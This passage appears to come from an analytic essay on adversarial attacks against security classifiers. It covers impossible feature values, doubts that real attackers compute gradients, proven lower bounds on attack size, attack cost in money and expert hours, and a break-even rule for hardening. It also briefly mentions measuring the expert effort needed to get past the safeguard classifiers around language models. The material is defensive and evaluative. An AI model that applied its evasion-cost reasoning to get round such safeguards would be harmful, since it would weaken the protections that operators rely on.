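The tabular tests by Yadav and colleagues provide some evidence about classifier families, because they report accuracy before and after CaFA adjusted the altered rows to fit the rules. In three of the nine combinations of dataset and budget, the accuracy ranking of the neural network, kernel ridge regression and the recursive feature machine changed after the adjustment. On the bank data at the largest budget, the neural network was more accurate than the recursive feature machine before the adjustment (78.5% versus 76.4%) but less accurate afterwards (64.6% versus 70.8%).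 The other two reversals involved gaps of less than 1.5 percentage points, and the ranking on the census data never changed. Excluding invalid rows may account for part of the change.

Validity matters even more when features can take only a few values. Rajhans and Khawarev describe the 48 features of their phishing data as having two or three possible values, and their largest budget was 0.3 standard deviations. Flipping a yes-or-no feature changes it by at least 2 standard deviations, and moving a feature with the values −1, 0 and 1 by one step changes it by at least 1. If their description holds for every feature, the attacks could succeed only by using impossible values, such as 0.1 for a feature that must be 0 or 1. With attacks limited to valid addresses, XGBoost's Robustness Index would then equal its accuracy without an attack, about 0.98, instead of the 0.362 measured under Square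 Attack. The random forest, which scored 0.793, could lead XGBoost by at most 0.02.

### Do real attackers work this way?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that this is why security teams have given little priority to defences against adversarial machine learning. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, for counterexamples and found no incident involving adversarial examples.

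They then obtained data from a security company's working detector of phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in the training data, but Apruzzese and colleagues found tricks that have been known for decades in a small number of the others. We can't settle the question with this sample because it contains only pages close to the decision boundary, and so excludes any page altered so well that the detector confidently accepted it.

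The paper's second case is Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The upper layers block attacks at scale, including searches that rely on many queries, and few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system's response is also delayed and depends on several layers, so a spammer may not get the clear answers to queries that the black-box attacks described earlier need.

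The third case is a 2021 contest described in CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*. Entrants received ten phishing pages and had to make seven models accept them without changing how the pages looked. Ties went to the team with fewer queries. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, both relying only on their knowledge of the field. But the third-placed team was the first to submit its solution and the winners were the last, although submission dates don't show how many hours each team worked.

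Other researchers have made similar arguments. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) points out that academics carried out some of the best-known "real-world" attacks without malice, and that other attacks would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence that an intruder has ever used gradients to evade detection.

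The lack of known cases of attackers computing gradients is weak evidence that none exist, because it is hard to tell from an altered page how the attacker found the alteration. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may be computing gradients without anyone being able to prove it yet. Attackers can also find alterations without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best ones.

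### The worst case as a floor

Worst-case measurements can be useful even if no attacker ever reaches the worst case. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if an attack exists in feature space under the corresponding limits. An attacker who can set features freely has every option that a real attacker has, so the smallest successful change in feature space is never larger than the smallest one possible with a real object. If a proof shows that no change smaller than 5 succeeds, then no real program, message or payment closer than that to the original can succeed either.

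Only a proved lower bound supports this argument. The test must also allow everything a real attacker can do. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier study of Android malware for capping the attack at 20 changed features, a limit real attackers don't face.

The floor is also a distance, and an attacker can cover a large distance with little effort, as with the copied code in the Android experiment. The floor doesn't limit attacks that avoid the classifier altogether, such as using a stolen password.

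### Money, computing time and expert hours

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) proposes measuring effort in money, using the example of a fraudster who disguises a $200 payment. Switching from an Android phone to an iPhone has a price, even though it makes little sense to ask whether the switch is a small change. Raising a value may also cost more than lowering it, whereas an ordinary distance is the same in both directions.

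They define the utility of an attack as

*u* = *g* − *c*,

where *g* is what the attacker gains and *c* is what the disguise costs. The attacker goes ahead only if *u* is at least some minimum profit. This can change which detector is better. Suppose evading detector P costs $250 for any payment, while evading detector Q costs $900 for a $200 payment and $100 for a $2,000 payment. Q costs twice as much to evade on average. But the fraudster will disguise only the large payment in either case, and makes $1,900 against Q and $1,750 against P. In their experiments, Kireev and colleagues found that defences which treat every input as equally important can do worse against attackers who value some inputs more than others.

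A defender rarely knows the attacker's exact costs. Kireev and colleagues point out that a lower bound is enough, because a system that withstands attackers with those costs also withstands attackers with higher costs.

Researchers seldom measure how much money an attack costs. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and those figures covered only expenses, while none of the 88 measured human work.

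Computing time is easier to record, but it may be a small part of the total effort. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, as saying that the expensive part is engineering a tool that can produce varied attacks with no obvious feature in common. The figure of 100 seconds per Android app excludes the time spent writing the attack software.

The cost per attack therefore depends on how often the attacker can reuse the tool. Suppose building it takes 200 hours of expert work at $100 an hour, and altering each app then takes 100 seconds on a computer that costs $1 an hour. The first altered app costs about $20,000. Over 10,000 apps, the average falls to about $2.03, including about 3 cents for computing.

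Expert hours measure this work better than queries or computing time do, and evaluators of the safeguard classifiers around language models now report them. These figures are still upper bounds, and they can drop sharply once someone publishes a working tool. To make them comparable, evaluators need to record the team's experience, the tools it started with and the hours it spent on failed attempts.

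### When is hardening worthwhile?

An operator can use these measurements to decide whether to harden a classifier. The Software Engineering Institute derives a simple rule from its formula for expected utility, in which *q* is the probability that an attacker has manipulated an input. The benefit of hardening is the improvement on manipulated inputs, and its cost is the loss on ordinary ones. Hardening pays when

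*q* × benefit > (1 − *q*) × cost.

Hardening breaks even when *q*, the share of inputs that attackers manipulate, equals loss / (gain + loss), where gain is the increase in accuracy under attack and loss is the decrease in ordinary accuracy. If the gain is 0.30 and the loss is 0.02, the break-even point is 0.02 / 0.32, or 6.25%, so hardening is worthwhile if attackers manipulate more than one input in 16.

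The break-even point is only as accurate as the estimate of the benefit. If the 0.30 came from an attack that used impossible inputs, and the improvement against real attacks is only 0.05, the break-even point rises to 0.02 / 0.07, or about 29%. Accuracy also counts a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. If one is much worse for an operator, the operator can use the same rule with the benefit and cost measured in money.

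The rule treats *q* as fixed, but hardening may lower it by making attacks less profitable. Suppose accuracy is 95% on ordinary inputs and 50% on manipulated ones, and hardening changes these to 93% and 80%. If *q* stays at 5%, hardening lowers expected accuracy from 92.75% to 92.35%. If hardening also drives most attackers away and *q* falls to 1%, expected accuracy rises to 92.87%. In this example, hardening improves expected accuracy only if *q* falls below about 1.9%.

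How far *q* falls depends on what attackers stand to gain. Raising the cost of evasion from $50 to $100 deters an attacker who expects to make $80, but not one who expects to make $2,000. Attackers who give up on this classifier may also switch to another route, so *q* can fall without reducing the operator's total losses.
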